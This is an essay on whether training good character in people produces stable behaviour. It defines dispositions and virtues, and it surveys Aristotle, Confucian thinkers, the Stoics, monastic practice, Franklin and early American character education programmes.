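# Training good character: what has been tried, and whether it produces stable behaviour

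## What is a disposition, and what would show that training had produced one?

Character training is the attempt to make people behave well by shaping their lasting tendencies to act, feel and judge. Parents do it at home, and schools, religious orders and states have done it on a larger scale through practice, example, reward, instruction and communal living. The English word "character" comes from the Greek *charaktêr*, which originally meant the mark on a coin, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character*. Virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that puts character first, goes back to Plato and Aristotle in the West and to Confucius and Mencius in the East. It declined in the nineteenth century and returned to English-speaking philosophy in the late 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003). Since the 1920s, psychologists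 have studied a related question, whether people have the broad, lasting traits that this tradition assumes.

To judge whether such training works, we first need to define what working would mean, and that takes a few terms. A single example can illustrate them all. Ruth is ten, and her school is trying to teach her not to cheat.

### Disposition, habit, trait and virtue

A disposition is a tendency to act, feel or judge in a certain way under certain conditions. A sugar cube is soluble even while it is dry, because it would dissolve if someone dropped it in water. In the same way, Ruth can have a disposition not to copy even when there is nothing to copy. On the simplest philosophical account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) covers at length, a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C occurred.

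That formula has well-known counterexamples that are useful for evaluating school programmes. A fragile glass in thick packing does not break when struck, so a disposition can be present while something blocks the behaviour. The behaviour can also occur without the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it will break when struck if a man nearby hates the sound of styrofoam and tears up any dish he hears. Similarly, Ruth does not copy with a teacher at her shoulder, but she may have no disposition against copying. In a third case, a dead electrical wire is attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. A school could produce something similar by having pupils recite an honesty pledge before every test. Ruth might then be sincerely honest, but only for the hour of each test.

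The philosopher John Doris (2002) sets these metaphysical puzzles aside and asks, in *Character and Consistency*, what evidence we need before crediting somebody with a trait. His standard is that, in conditions relevant to the trait, the person shows the relevant behaviour with a probability markedly above chance. A single lapse does not refute the attribution. But at least some of the conditions have to be "diagnostic", meaning unfavourable enough that the behaviour does not come easily to everyone. For example, if no child in a class copies during a test while the teacher walks between the desks, we learn nothing about one pupil's honesty from the fact that she didn't copy.

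A habit is a disposition that comes from repetition and needs little thought. Ruth keeps her eyes on her own desk because she has done so two hundred times. A trait is a broader disposition that characterises a person, such as shyness or diligence. Not every trait is a moral one. Character traits are commonly distinguished from other traits, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by the fact that people are morally responsible for them, though philosophers have not agreed on this.

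A virtue is a settled good disposition of action, feeling and motive, guided by judgement. Ruth would need much more than the habit to have one. If she keeps her eyes down because she is afraid of being caught, then on the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy she is not acting as an honest person would, however regularly she does it. She would have to treat "that would be cheating" as a reason in itself. Her honesty would also show outside the exam room, in the friends she picks and in whether she laughs at a story about a clever swindle. Aristotle, who held that people acquire virtues by practice, set three conditions for acting virtuously in Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*: the person knows what she is doing, chooses the act for itself, and acts from a formed and stable character. He draws a comparison with grammar, since someone can write a grammatical sentence by luck,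 or because another person prompted it, without knowing grammar.

The "guided by judgement" part is practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for and to act on it. Suppose Ruth sees an adult reading questions aloud to a classmate and reports him for cheating, but the school has arranged this because he cannot read well. She means well but misjudges the situation. Children often do this, which is one reason Aristotelians hesitate to call even very nice children virtuous.

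### Why continence can pass for virtue

Another child, Daniel, sits at the next desk. Ruth has no wish to copy, but Daniel wants to very much. He can see her answers clearly and holds back because he thinks copying is wrong. Doing the right thing against a contrary desire is called continence. In the chapter *Continence and incontinence not identical with keeping and breaking a resolution*, Aristotle contrasts the continent man with the temperate man, who has the virtue. Neither acts against reason for the sake of bodily pleasure, but only the continent man has bad desires.

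An observer who sees only conduct cannot tell the two children apart, since both hand in their own work. Aristotle suggested looking at the pleasure or pain that goes with the act, so that a man who abstains but is vexed about it is not yet temperate. This is sensible advice for a parent, but a researcher would find it hard to apply to four hundred pupils. It is harder still because a third kind of child also hands in their own work but would copy if the teacher left the room.

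Struggling to act well does not always count against a person. Virtue ethicists distinguish difficulty caused by circumstances from difficulty caused by a flaw in character. A very poor woman who sees a stranger drop a full purse and returns it deserves more credit because her poverty makes returning it harder. She deserves no extra credit if it is hard only because she likes to keep other people's things.

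How much this matters depends on what the training is for. A head teacher who only wants fair examinations could be content if every pupil were like Daniel. Restraint might weaken over the years where a lack of temptation would not, but that is a guess about psychology and does not follow from the definitions.

### Stability and consistency

Ruth sits a spelling test every Friday. If she never copies, her conduct is stable, meaning she behaves the same way when the same kind of situation recurs. Consistency is a stronger property, because it requires her to show the same trait across different kinds of situation. If she is consistently honest, she also does her own homework, keeps to the rules of a board game, and owns up when she breaks a window. In Doris's definition, these situations "may vary widely in their conduciveness" to the behaviour, so a consistently honest person is honest in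 some situations where honesty is awkward.

A global trait shows across many kinds of situation, while a local trait shows only in a narrow kind. Doris thinks that people commonly have local traits, and that these can be so narrow that someone always helps in one situation but never in a very similar one. He doubts that broad words such as "honest" or "compassionate" fit most people's behaviour, because he reads the experiments as showing that small changes in a situation shift behaviour too easily. This view is called situationism. In his terms, Ruth could have a perfectly stable trait that is no wider than honesty on Friday spelling tests.

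One weakness of this scheme, identified in the review of Doris's *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that Doris never gives a satisfactory account of what a "situation" is. A man might be honest at work and dishonest at home, or honest at work about money but not about his own ambitions, and the theory does not settle how narrowly to define a situation. The people under study may also classify situations differently from the researchers. If Ruth thinks of sharing homework answers as helping a friend, she will look inconsistent to a researcher who counts it as cheating. The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar argues similarly that conduct that looks erratic from outside can make sense given a person's own values and plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) includes her argument among the replies to situationism.

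Stable behaviour can also mislead. Most people face fairly similar situations from day to day, as Doris notes, and regular surroundings will produce regular behaviour whatever dispositions people have. Ruth's record of honesty on Fridays may owe a good deal to how her teacher runs the class that day. Even when consistency does come from a disposition, it need not be good. Doris gives the example of a Nazi who refuses every bribe to spare Jews.

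### Four tests of training

Four questions follow for any programme that claims to form character.

1. Does behaviour change, compared with the behaviour of similar people who did not get the training? Ruth will be a year older at the end of the school year whatever the school does, and children change as they grow.
2. Does the change last? Aristotle thought of a virtue as a state that is hard to alter. A difference in the week after the last lesson is weak evidence of that.
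3. Does it carry over to settings that the training did not cover? This is transfer. It is related to consistency, but consistency describes a person, while transfer is an effect of training.
4. Does it hold when nobody is watching, or when right conduct is costly? These are the diagnostic situations, in which fear of the teacher and plain convenience no longer do the work.

In what follows these are the comparison, durability, transfer and pressure tests.

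The comparison test requires groups that were alike to begin with. If the school offers an honesty course to volunteers, the families who sign up probably already differed from the rest. Random assignment avoids this by using a lottery to decide who gets the course. With enough children, the two groups start out alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that the course had an effect. When researchers randomly assign whole schools, as they often must, they need a large number of schools, because six schools can be badly matched even with three thousand pupils.

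Effect size, written *g*, is the trained group's average minus the untrained group's average, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. Suppose pupils mark their own spelling tests, and untrained pupils change three wrong answers on average while trained pupils change two. If the standard deviation is two, *g* is 0.5 in favour of the training. With bell-shaped scores, the average trained pupil then does better than about 69 per cent of the untrained ones, compared with 58 per cent at a *g* of 0.2. The same *g* can result from every child improving slightly or from a few improving greatly.

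In a hypothetical trial, Ruth's school runs a ten-week honesty course for half its pupils, chosen at random. The researchers secretly copy each paper before the pupils mark their own, so they can count the changed answers. They do the same with marked homework. The figures here are invented, with a standard deviation of two throughout.

| Situation | Answers changed, trained pupils | Answers changed, untrained pupils | *g* in favour of training |
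|---|---|---|---|
| Friday spelling test, week after the course | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Friday spelling test, a year later | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics homework, week after the course | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.00 |
| Spelling test with a prize and no teacher in the room, week after the course | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.05 |

The school could truthfully report that its course cut cheating by a third, but the course passed only the comparison test and failed the other three. Perhaps the pupils realised that this teacher now cared about honest marking in this lesson, and complied until the novelty wore off. If the Friday difference had instead lasted all year while the homework figures stayed level, the course would have produced something like one of Doris's local traits. If the difference had also appeared in homework and vanished only when a prize was on offer, the pupils would have learned to be honest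 when they had little to gain by cheating. Even passing all four tests would not show that the pupils were virtuous, since a school full of pupils as determined as Daniel would produce the same figures.

### Why the measures disagree

Secretly copying papers is expensive and raises ethical questions, so researchers often give pupils questionnaires about themselves or have teachers rate them instead. They usually check whether these methods agree with observed conduct by calculating the correlation between the two.

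A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two measurements go together across a group. If the measurements are plotted against each other, a correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. A middling correlation is easy to overrate. If self-rated honesty and observed honesty correlate at 0.2, and both have bell-shaped scores, a child in the upper half on one is in the upper half on the other about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. At 0.8, it is about 80 times in 100. A correlation alone does not show what causes what.

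Doris quotes an earlier review in which self-report and behavioural measures of traits often showed "a minimal correlation, or none at all". Later work on self-control has found the same mismatch, though researchers disagree somewhat about the reason. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, attribute it partly to the poor reliability of many behavioural measures. A child who takes the same task twice may get quite different scores, which limits how closely those scores can correlate with any other measure. Dang and colleagues also point out that answering a question and performing a task are different processes. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* gives more weight to this second explanation, arguing that unreliability is not enough to account for the gap because ratings and tasks measure different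 aspects of control.

Self-report has several known faults. *What Technology Can and Cannot Do to Support Assessment of Non-cognitive Skills* notes that pupils may misread items, lack insight into themselves, or give the answer that looks good. Pupils also judge themselves by different standards, a problem called reference bias. Education Next's *The Limitations of Self-Report Measures of Non-Cognitive Skills* gives the example of two children with different ideas of a hard worker. One thinks of someone who does all her homework well before bedtime and also reviews her notes from the day. The other thinks of someone who brings the assignments home and tries to do them, even if most are still unfinished the next morning. These children could give themselves the same rating and work very differently. Reference bias is a particular problem in character training because the training may change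 the standard pupils use. After ten weeks of lessons, a pupil might count a peek at a friend's page as cheating for the first time and rate herself as less honest than before. Or she might have learned which answer the school would like her to give.

Teachers have the advantage of seeing a child over many months, but they see her mostly in class and mostly while she knows they are there. Their ratings can also reflect the child's race, gender or social background. *The relationship between below average cognitive ability at age 5 years* acknowledges this risk in its own data. A teacher who has just delivered an honesty course also knows who took it and probably hopes it worked, which could bias the ratings.

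Questionnaires can measure a disposition better than observed conduct does. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* compared a behavioural task with questionnaires among pupils at low-income French schools, and found that the task predicted related outcomes less well. Teacher questionnaires, which researchers had expected to do worst, correlated most strongly with behaviour and school results. One likely reason is that a rating sums up many performances, while a task records only one. A task can also draw out a child's best effort rather than her ordinary conduct.

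That study concerned socio-emotional skills in general, whereas people who cheat try to hide it. A teacher may be a good judge of whether Ruth is patient or organised and still have no idea what she does with the answer sheet when she is alone. For the pressure test, then, there is little substitute for watching what children do when they believe nobody is checking, preferably more than once.

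## How did ancient and religious traditions train virtue?

In Plato's dialogue *Meno* (reprinted in Benjamin Jowett's translation in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 3*), a young visitor to Athens asks Socrates whether people get virtue by teaching, by practice, by nature or in some other way. Socrates doubts that anyone can teach it, and he points to the sons of four admired Athenian statesmen. Themistocles had his son trained to stand upright on a horse and throw a javelin. Pericles made his two sons unrivalled horsemen, and Thucydides (the politician, not the historian) sent his two to the best wrestling masters in the city. Aristides also gave his son the best teachers. Yet neither Socrates nor the man he is talking to will claim that any of these six sons was an especially good man. Socrates argues that fathers who paid for riding and wrestling lessons would surely have passed on their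 own goodness if they could.

This is weak evidence. Socrates picked the four fathers himself and says nothing about the sons of ordinary men. He also picked them because they were exceptional, and an exceptional man's son will usually look ordinary beside him even if the father taught him a good deal.

Socrates then asks how the statesmen managed to act well if they had no knowledge they could teach. He answers that they had true opinions. A man who has never been to Larisa but guesses the road correctly will get his companions there as well as a man who knows the way. But Plato had already noticed the problem of durability. Socrates says that true opinions don't last unless people understand the reasons for them, and he compares them to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless someone tied them down. The dialogue ends with Socrates suggesting that virtue is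 a gift from the gods, unless some statesman can make another person a statesman.

In Plato's *Protagoras*, translated by W. R. M. Lamb in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2* (1924), Protagoras argues that virtue can be taught. He had an obvious interest in this answer, since he charged young men fees for improving them. He says people pity a neighbour who is ugly or puny, because those traits come from nature or bad luck, but scold and punish injustice. A sensible person, he argues, punishes to prevent the next offence, since he can't undo the last one, and this makes sense only if people can learn to be just. The argument shows that the Athenians believed justice could be learned, but not that they were right. Punishment can also keep people in line through fear alone, as with a child who would copy if the teacher left the room.

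Protagoras says the training begins as soon as a child understands speech. His nurse, mother, tutor and father tell him of each act whether it is just or unjust, and if he won't obey they straighten him with threats and blows, like a bent piece of wood. At school he memorises poems about good men so that he will want to be like them. Music lessons are meant to make him gentler, and physical training to stop a weak body from making him a coward. After school the city trains him through its laws, which Protagoras compares to the faint lines a writing master draws for pupils to follow. Protagoras expects the training to fail with some people, and he says cities banish or kill those they find incurable.

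Protagoras explains why good men have ordinary sons by imagining a city that could survive only if everyone played the flute. Everyone would teach everyone else, and the sons of good players would often turn out worse than the sons of bad ones, because the remaining differences would come from natural talent. Even the worst would play well compared with someone who had never touched a flute. This is a good argument, because when all children get much the same schooling, the schooling explains little of the difference between them, however much it has done for them all.

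Protagoras's claim is also hard to test, because a test would need people who have had no moral upbringing. His example is fictional, a chorus of savages in a comedy of his time. Aristotle, Mencius, Xunzi, the Stoics, Benedict and Ignatius had no real comparison group either, so their accounts are hypotheses, though they come from people with long experience of teaching.

### Aristotle's habituation, step by step

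The most detailed Greek hypothesis is Aristotle's, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He thinks nature gives people the capacity for virtue but not virtue itself, which they acquire through habituation. This means acquiring a disposition by repeatedly doing the acts that express it. He says people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building, whereas nobody can train a stone to rise, even by throwing it upwards ten thousand times.

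For Aristotle, the learner begins by acting under guidance, because practice alone can make him worse as well as better. Playing the lyre produces bad lyre-players as well as good ones, and a boy who runs from every danger is practising cowardice. The guide has to steer him towards the mean, which is the amount of fear, anger or spending that suits the person and the occasion. The guide can't find this amount by averaging. If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, six would still be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. People also tend towards different extremes, so a timid child and a reckless one need different practice. Aristotle advises each person to pull towards the opposite extreme, as one straightens a bent stick.

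The learner practises more than action. Curzer (2023) also lists habits of perception, passion, desire and choice, and says that if virtue resembles a skill, it is a complex one like cabinet-making rather than a simple one like hammering.

The learner must also come to enjoy the right things. Aristotle credits Plato with the view that a good upbringing teaches children to take pleasure and pain in what they should. He thinks this matters because people do wrong for pleasure and avoid doing right because it hurts. He treats punishment as a kind of medicine, since it attaches pain to what had been pleasant. Without this change in feeling, the training produces at best a continent person like Daniel.

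Practical wisdom comes last and takes longest. Aristotle observes that young people can be good at geometry but are not expected to be practically wise, because that requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes years to acquire. A child may be naturally brave or fair-minded, but without judgement can go badly wrong, like a strong body that stumbles heavily because it cannot see. Ruth made this kind of mistake when she reported her classmate. A person with judgement but no virtue is merely clever at getting whatever he wants. Virtue sets the right aim and practical wisdom finds the means, so in Aristotle's view nobody fully has one without the other. Some recent critics of moral training think it usually fails to develop practical wisdom.

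In the last chapter of the *Ethics*, Aristotle argues that moral training needs the support of law. Arguments can encourage young people who already love what is noble, he says, but most people live by their feelings and respond more to fear of punishment than to shame. Upbringing therefore has to prepare the soul before argument can do any good, as a farmer prepares earth for seed. He wants laws to regulate how children grow up and to keep regulating adults, because adults need practice too. He adds that people resent a general rule less than a parent or ruler who blocks their impulses, though he admits that a father can fit the training to the child better than a city can. Sparta was nearly the only city he could name whose lawgiver had attended to upbringing.

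Aristotle expected training in virtue to go wrong often. Some people would practise the wrong acts, and others would talk philosophy, believing this made them good. He compared the second group to patients who listen carefully to the doctor but do nothing he says. He thought that even with every good influence present, we might have to be content with "some tincture of virtue". He also called goodness rare, which philosophers now cite when psychologists report that few people behave consistently well.

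### How can someone do just acts before being just?

Aristotle himself points out that this account seems circular. If people become just by doing just acts, it seems they must already be just to do them. He answers that a learner can do what a just person would do before meeting the three conditions for acting virtuously, as a pupil can write a correct sentence before knowing grammar. Repetition is supposed to bring the learner to meet those conditions.

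This removes the contradiction but doesn't fully explain how practice produces virtue. In *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, Curzer (2002) divides virtue into five components: recognising which acts are virtuous, understanding why they are, wanting to do them for their own sake, being disposed to do them, and being disposed to have the right feelings. Repetition could plausibly produce a disposition to act. Aristotle assigns the understanding to teaching, and in the *Politics* he gives music a part in training the feelings. It is less clear how doing what you are told would teach you to recognise just acts, or make you want to do them because they are just.

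Burnyeat (1980) gives the best-known answer in *Aristotle on learning to be good*. He uses Aristotle's distinction between "the that" (knowing that an act is just) and "the because" (understanding why). A child is first told that sharing is just and takes it on trust. Then, by sharing under guidance, she comes to enjoy it, and through enjoying it she discovers for herself that it is worth doing. When she now says she has learned that sharing is just, she means something that a child who has only been told so cannot mean. She isn't yet virtuous, since she still lacks "the because", but she now knows something that later teaching can explain.

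Curzer objects that learners mostly don't enjoy virtuous acts. A frightened recruit gets no pleasure from standing his ground, and a child with a big appetite gets none from stopping at one slice. Aristotle concedes that brave acts can be painful even for the brave. Appealing to enjoyment also risks circular reasoning again. If a child enjoys sharing *because it is just*, she already cares about justice, so the enjoyment can't be what made her care. Curzer thinks people instead learn virtue mainly through pain. They first avoid wrongdoing because they fear punishment, then out of shame, and later because they regret what they did and don't want to feel that way again.

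Curzer's objection counts against the claim that pleasure explains the whole process. But the stages he proposes are partly his own reconstruction, and a child could easily be shamed out of grabbing at age four and enjoy sharing at seven. Both men are interpreting Aristotle, and no reading of Aristotle can settle which of them is right about children.

### Is habituation just drill?

Scholars have also argued about how much thinking habituation involves. Aristotle says that virtues of character come from habit and virtues of thought mainly from teaching. Some readers have concluded that habituation is mindless conditioning of the part of the soul that doesn't reason. That would create what the philosopher R. S. Peters called the paradox of moral education. The training is supposed to produce a reflective person who acts for her own reasons, but years of drill seem unlikely to do that.

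Burnyeat's account conflicts with this reading, since his learner gains knowledge as she practises. Sherman (1989), in *The fabric of character*, also argues that most accounts of Aristotle on moral education neglect its intellectual side, and she counts moral perception and choice among the things upbringing develops. Curzer replies that both of them include teaching in what Aristotle meant to be a separate, earlier process. He argues that pointing out to a child which acts are virtuous is instruction, and that instruction comes after this process, as sowing comes after ploughing.

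Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, gives two good reasons to doubt such a strict division. Aristotle wants habituation to continue through adult life, so any teaching must happen alongside it. He also says that learners need teachers to practise well, whereas mere drill would need only someone to enforce it. She adds that, in Aristotle's view, the part of the soul in question can listen to reason and be persuaded by it, as a child listens to a father. The textual case against reading habituation as mindless drill is therefore strong. Hardly anyone explicitly defends this mechanical reading, and Vigani thinks Curzer's critics are unfair to attribute it to him. It seems to have had more influence on how character is taught. Robertson (1998) complains that modern advocates of character education tend to treat practice as mechanically repeating a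 type of act.

Vigani tests her view on a habit that seems mindless, saying "please" and "thank you". She argues that the way parents usually instil it also encourages a child to reflect, even without explicit lessons. To explain why habits last, she uses the psychologist Wendy Wood's definition of a habit as a mental association between a cue in the context and a response, formed by repeating the action in that context for a reward. Once formed, the habit can continue after the rewards stop. But if the response depends on a cue, there is no obvious reason to expect it where the cue is missing, and Vigani's argument doesn't resolve this problem. A child who says "thank you" to her grandmother without thinking may not think to thank a bus driver, unless practice has taught her to notice when somebody has done her a kindness.

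### Mencius and Xunzi: growing sprouts or bending wood

The Confucian philosophers Mencius (fourth century BC) and Xunzi (third century BC) disagreed about what training has to start from. Mencius held that everyone has the beginnings of virtue, which he called sprouts. In the *Mencius* he asks the reader to imagine suddenly seeing a small child about to fall into a well. He says anyone would feel alarm and compassion, and not because they wanted the parents' gratitude or a good reputation. He calls this compassion the sprout of benevolence, and he calls shame, deference and a sense of right and wrong the sprouts of three other virtues.

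For Mencius, training means extending feelings such as compassion from cases where they come easily to others where they ought to apply. His example is a king who spared an ox on its way to sacrifice because he couldn't bear its frightened look. Mencius tells him that a man who can feel for an ox can also feel for his subjects, and that he has failed to do so. In modern terms, the king has a local trait, and Mencius tries to broaden it by showing him that the two cases are alike. Nothing in the text shows that the king governed better afterwards.

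Mencius thought that neglect and impatience damage people's character. He tells of a farmer who killed his seedlings by pulling on them to help them grow. He also describes a mountain that people assumed was naturally bare, though woodcutters and grazing animals had stripped its trees. He says people make the same mistake when they see a man with no goodness left and assume he never had any. Mencius thought poverty did similar harm. He told rulers that ordinary people without a secure livelihood would not keep steady hearts, and that letting them fall into crime and then punishing them was a way of trapping them.

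Xunzi thought there were no such sprouts to rely on. In the chapter of the *Xunzi* titled "Human Nature Is Bad", he says that people are born fond of profit and prone to envy, and that they end up fighting if they simply follow these tendencies. They become good through deliberate effort, as crooked wood becomes straight only after someone steams it and presses it into shape. (Protagoras and Aristotle also used the image of bent wood, but neither thought human nature as a whole was crooked.) This effort requires a teacher and ritual, which includes how to eat, dress, greet people and mourn, as well as religious ceremony. The rules of ritual give desires and feelings a fixed form. Mourning rites, for instance, make a person with little feeling do more than he would have done, and set a date by which a person overcome with grief must return to ordinary life. Xunzi thought that after years of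 this, a person's desires themselves change.

Xunzi worried most about learning that never gets beyond words. He said a petty man's learning goes in at the ear and out at the mouth, which are only a few inches apart. He also warned against studying the classics without a living teacher to show what they mean in practice.

Xunzi's theory has a circularity problem like Aristotle's. If human nature is bad and people become good through rituals, who was good enough to invent the rituals? Xunzi answers that the ancient sages had the same nature as everyone else and worked out the rituals through long effort, as a potter makes pots by skill rather than by nature. This explains how the sages could have invented rituals, but it doesn't explain very well why they wanted to.

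Mencius and Xunzi disagreed less than it can seem. Both thought that anyone could become a sage, but that almost nobody would without sustained work. Their views still predict different failures. If Mencius is right, a programme that forces the pace will damage good tendencies that are already growing. Xunzi's view implies that good feelings will take a long time to appear if a programme just waits for them.

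### Stoic exercises

The Stoics of the Roman period left some of the most practical instructions. They aimed to train judgement, because they believed that an emotion such as anger depends on a judgement, such as the belief that somebody has done you a real injury. If you changed the judgement, they thought, the anger would go. Unlike Aristotle, who wanted people to get angry to the right degree, the Stoics wanted to eliminate anger altogether.

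The Stoics practised exercises throughout the day. In his notes to himself, the emperor Marcus Aurelius prepares at dawn to meet meddling, ungrateful and arrogant people, so that he won't be caught off guard. Epictetus, a former slave who taught philosophy in Greece, wanted his students to stop at each impression during the day and question it before agreeing to it. In *On Anger*, Seneca describes his evening review. When the lamp is out and his wife has fallen silent, he goes back over everything he has said and done. He finds, for instance, that he spoke too sharply to a man who needed correcting and so offended him without improving him. He tells himself not to do it again, and forgives himself.

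Epictetus also had a theory of habit close to Aristotle's. He thought every outburst of anger strengthens the disposition to be angry, so he advised people to hold back from anger and count the days they managed without it. A man who used to lose his temper daily might get it down to every second day, then every third, and if he managed thirty days he should offer a sacrifice to God. The count is a rough measure of progress, since a man could also stay calm for a month because little happened to provoke him.

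Epictetus expected his students to go wrong by showing off what they had learned. They could explain difficult Stoic books and still lose their composure when something bad happened to them. Sheep, he says, don't bring their grass to the shepherd to show how much they have eaten, but digest it and produce wool.

### The monastery and the examen

Stoics practised in the middle of ordinary life, whereas Benedict of Nursia built an entire way of life around the training. His *Rule*, written for monks in sixth-century Italy, aims to form humility and obedience, mainly through a fixed timetable. It sets hours for communal prayer, manual work and reading, forbids private property, and puts each monk under an abbot. Entry is deliberately hard. A newcomer has to keep knocking for several days, then spend a year as a novice and hear the whole *Rule* read aloud three times, so that he knows what he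 is promising when he vows to stay.

Benedict describes the intended change in a chapter on twelve steps of humility. A monk begins by keeping the rules out of fear of hell. At the top of the steps he keeps them without effort, as if by nature, out of love of Christ, good habit and delight in virtue. Aristotle had described much the same change from continence to virtue. Even before a monk reaches the top, Benedict gives him no credit for obeying if he grumbles in his heart.

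Benedict set out in detail how to deal with disobedience. A disobedient monk first gets private warnings, then a public rebuke, then exclusion from common meals and prayer, then a beating, and finally expulsion, although the monastery may take him back up to three times. Benedict also warned the abbot against correcting monks too zealously, comparing it to scraping rust off a pot so hard that the pot breaks. He distrusted monks who moved between monasteries and never stayed long enough for the life to change them.

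Benedict required monks who returned from a journey to ask the others to pray for any faults they had committed on the road. He also forbade them to talk about what they had seen outside, because he thought such talk did great harm. He evidently didn't assume that monks who behaved well in the monastery would do so outside it. His solution was to keep them inside, which may well have worked, but it means that a lifetime of good behaviour in a monastery is little evidence of how well a monk would have behaved elsewhere.

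Ignatius of Loyola founded the Jesuits in the sixteenth century. They worked outside monasteries and moved often, so they needed a practice they could do anywhere. His *Spiritual Exercises* sets out two kinds of examen, or examination of conscience. The general examen is a prayer in five parts: the person gives thanks, asks for the grace to know his sins, goes through the day hour by hour, asks forgiveness, and resolves to do better.

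In the particular examen, a person works on one fault at a time. When he gets up, he resolves to avoid it. Each time he slips, he puts his hand to his chest, which he can do in company without anyone noticing. After the midday meal and again after supper, he goes back over the hours and marks a dot for each lapse, using a separate line for each review. He compares the day's second line with the first, each day with the day before, and each week with the week before.

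The particular examen comes closest of these procedures to collecting data. But the dots are a person's own record of his lapses, so they have the same weakness as a pupil's rating of her own honesty. The count could rise while his behaviour improved, because the training is meant to make him better at noticing the fault. Ignatius saw a related danger in people with very delicate consciences, who begin to find sin where there is none. He advised them to become a little less exacting, and told people with coarse consciences to become more so.

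## How have modern schools and states tried to form character?

### Franklin's chart

Benjamin Franklin, the American printer and statesman, kept a daily record of his faults much like the one Ignatius had recommended, but deliberately left out the doctrines of any particular sect. He describes it in a chapter of his autobiography, reprinted by Standard Ebooks as *Plan for Attaining Moral Perfection*. As a young man he set out to live without committing any fault, but soon found that while he guarded against one, he would commit another. He concluded that believing in virtue wasn't enough, and that he would have to break his bad habits and form good ones.

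Franklin listed thirteen virtues: temperance, silence, order, resolution, frugality, industry, sincerity, justice, moderation, cleanliness, tranquillity, chastity and humility. He wrote a short rule for each and ordered them so that the early ones would help with the later ones. Temperance came first because he needed a clear head to keep watch on himself. Frugality and industry would get him out of debt, which would make it easier to be sincere and just. He gave each virtue a week of close attention and made no special effort with the other twelve, but every evening he marked a black spot for each fault against any of them. The full course took thirteen weeks, so he could complete four in a year.

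He found more faults than he had expected, but the marks recording them became fewer. Erasing old marks wore holes in the paper, so he switched to ivory sheets that he could wipe clean. Later he did one course a year, then one every few years, and finally none.

Benjamin Franklin failed to learn order. He blamed this partly on his work, since a master printer has to see customers when they turn up, and partly on a good memory, which had let him get by without putting things away. He added humility to his list of virtues after a friend told him that people found him proud, and he trained himself to stop contradicting others and to avoid words like "certainly". By his own account, this became so easy that perhaps nobody had heard him say anything dogmatic for fifty years. But he admitted that he had acquired only the appearance of humility, and that if he ever conquered his pride he would probably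 be proud of it. If he remembered correctly, he had changed his behaviour for half a century without gaining the motive that a virtue requires. The new manner also helped him win arguments, which may be why it lasted.

In his late seventies, Franklin judged that his attempt to improve himself by charting his faults had made him a better and happier man than he would otherwise have been. He couldn't know this, because he couldn't see how he would have turned out without the chart. A young man diligent enough to track his own laziness would probably have been industrious anyway.

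### Readers, prefects and Scouts

Franklin chose to train himself as an adult, but most schoolchildren don't choose their moral training. In the nineteenth century, many American schools tried to form character through reading lessons. The McGuffey Readers, a series of textbooks that the Presbyterian minister William McGuffey began in 1836, taught children to read with stories and verses in praise of honesty, thrift, punctuality, hard work and piety. The idea was much the same as Protagoras's, that children who memorise enough good examples will want to copy them. The books' enormous sales show that schools wanted them, but are not evidence of how the children behaved.

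Thomas Arnold, headmaster of the English boarding school Rugby from 1828 to 1842, tried to form character through the boys' influence on one another. He gave the oldest boys authority over the younger ones and expected them to set the standard of behaviour. He also preached to the whole school in chapel and removed boys he thought were a bad influence. His admirers pointed out how serious and dutiful Rugby boys were when they reached university. However, removing the worst boys would make the remaining boys better on average even if no boy improved.

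Robert Baden-Powell, a British army officer, applied a similar idea outdoors when he founded the Boy Scouts in 1908. Scouts promised on their honour to keep a Scout Law, worked in small patrols led by one of the boys, and tried to do a good turn every day. This was close to Aristotle's habituation, because the boys practised good acts together and were supposed to enjoy it. The Scouts' main evidence for their method was the movement's fast growth, which showed that boys liked Scouting but not whether it improved their character.

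### The American character education movement

From about 1900 to 1940, American educators tried to make character training a regular part of public schooling. Reformers worried about crowded cities, factory work and immigration. Roughly 15 million immigrants arrived between 1900 and 1915, according to the teaching guide *1916 Children's Code of Morality*. In 1916 an anonymous businessman offered $5,000 for the best moral code for children. A Supreme Court justice, a Yale philosopher and the head of a national women's organisation judged the entries. Some newspapers objected that children already had the Ten Commandments. The organisers answered that the commandments were written for adults, and that the one against coveting a neighbour's wife had little relevance to children.

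The winner was William Hutchins, the president of Berea College, who wrote ten "laws of right living" that described how a good American behaves. Later printings varied a little. The Virginia Teacher (1924), for example, published a version with eleven laws. Most of the laws came with promises for the child to make, such as keeping her temper, playing fair and being careful with money. One promise was "I will not do wrong in the hope of not being found out." It covers the behaviour that the pressure test checks, but making the promise doesn't show that a child will keep it.

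Promoters marketed the code to school superintendents, according to Bunk's *Yes, Schools Should Teach Morality. But Whose Morals?*. The newspaper article *Moral Lessons* reported in 1927 that Boston and other cities based their courses on it. A second competition offered $20,000 for a plan to teach the laws, and a group of Iowa professors and school administrators won it. They proposed that teachers work character into existing lessons instead of adding new ones, and that the judgement of other pupils, more than the teacher's authority, enforce the rules. Student clubs also relied on peer influence. By the 1920s and 1930s, nearly every American school was doing something to develop character, according to ASCD's research review *In Search of Effective Character Education* (1993).

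The movement's evidence for its codes was mostly the approval of respectable adults. Judges chose Hutchins's code, and a panel of 74 experts reviewed another for younger children. Such approval can show that a code is suitable for children, but not that they will follow it.

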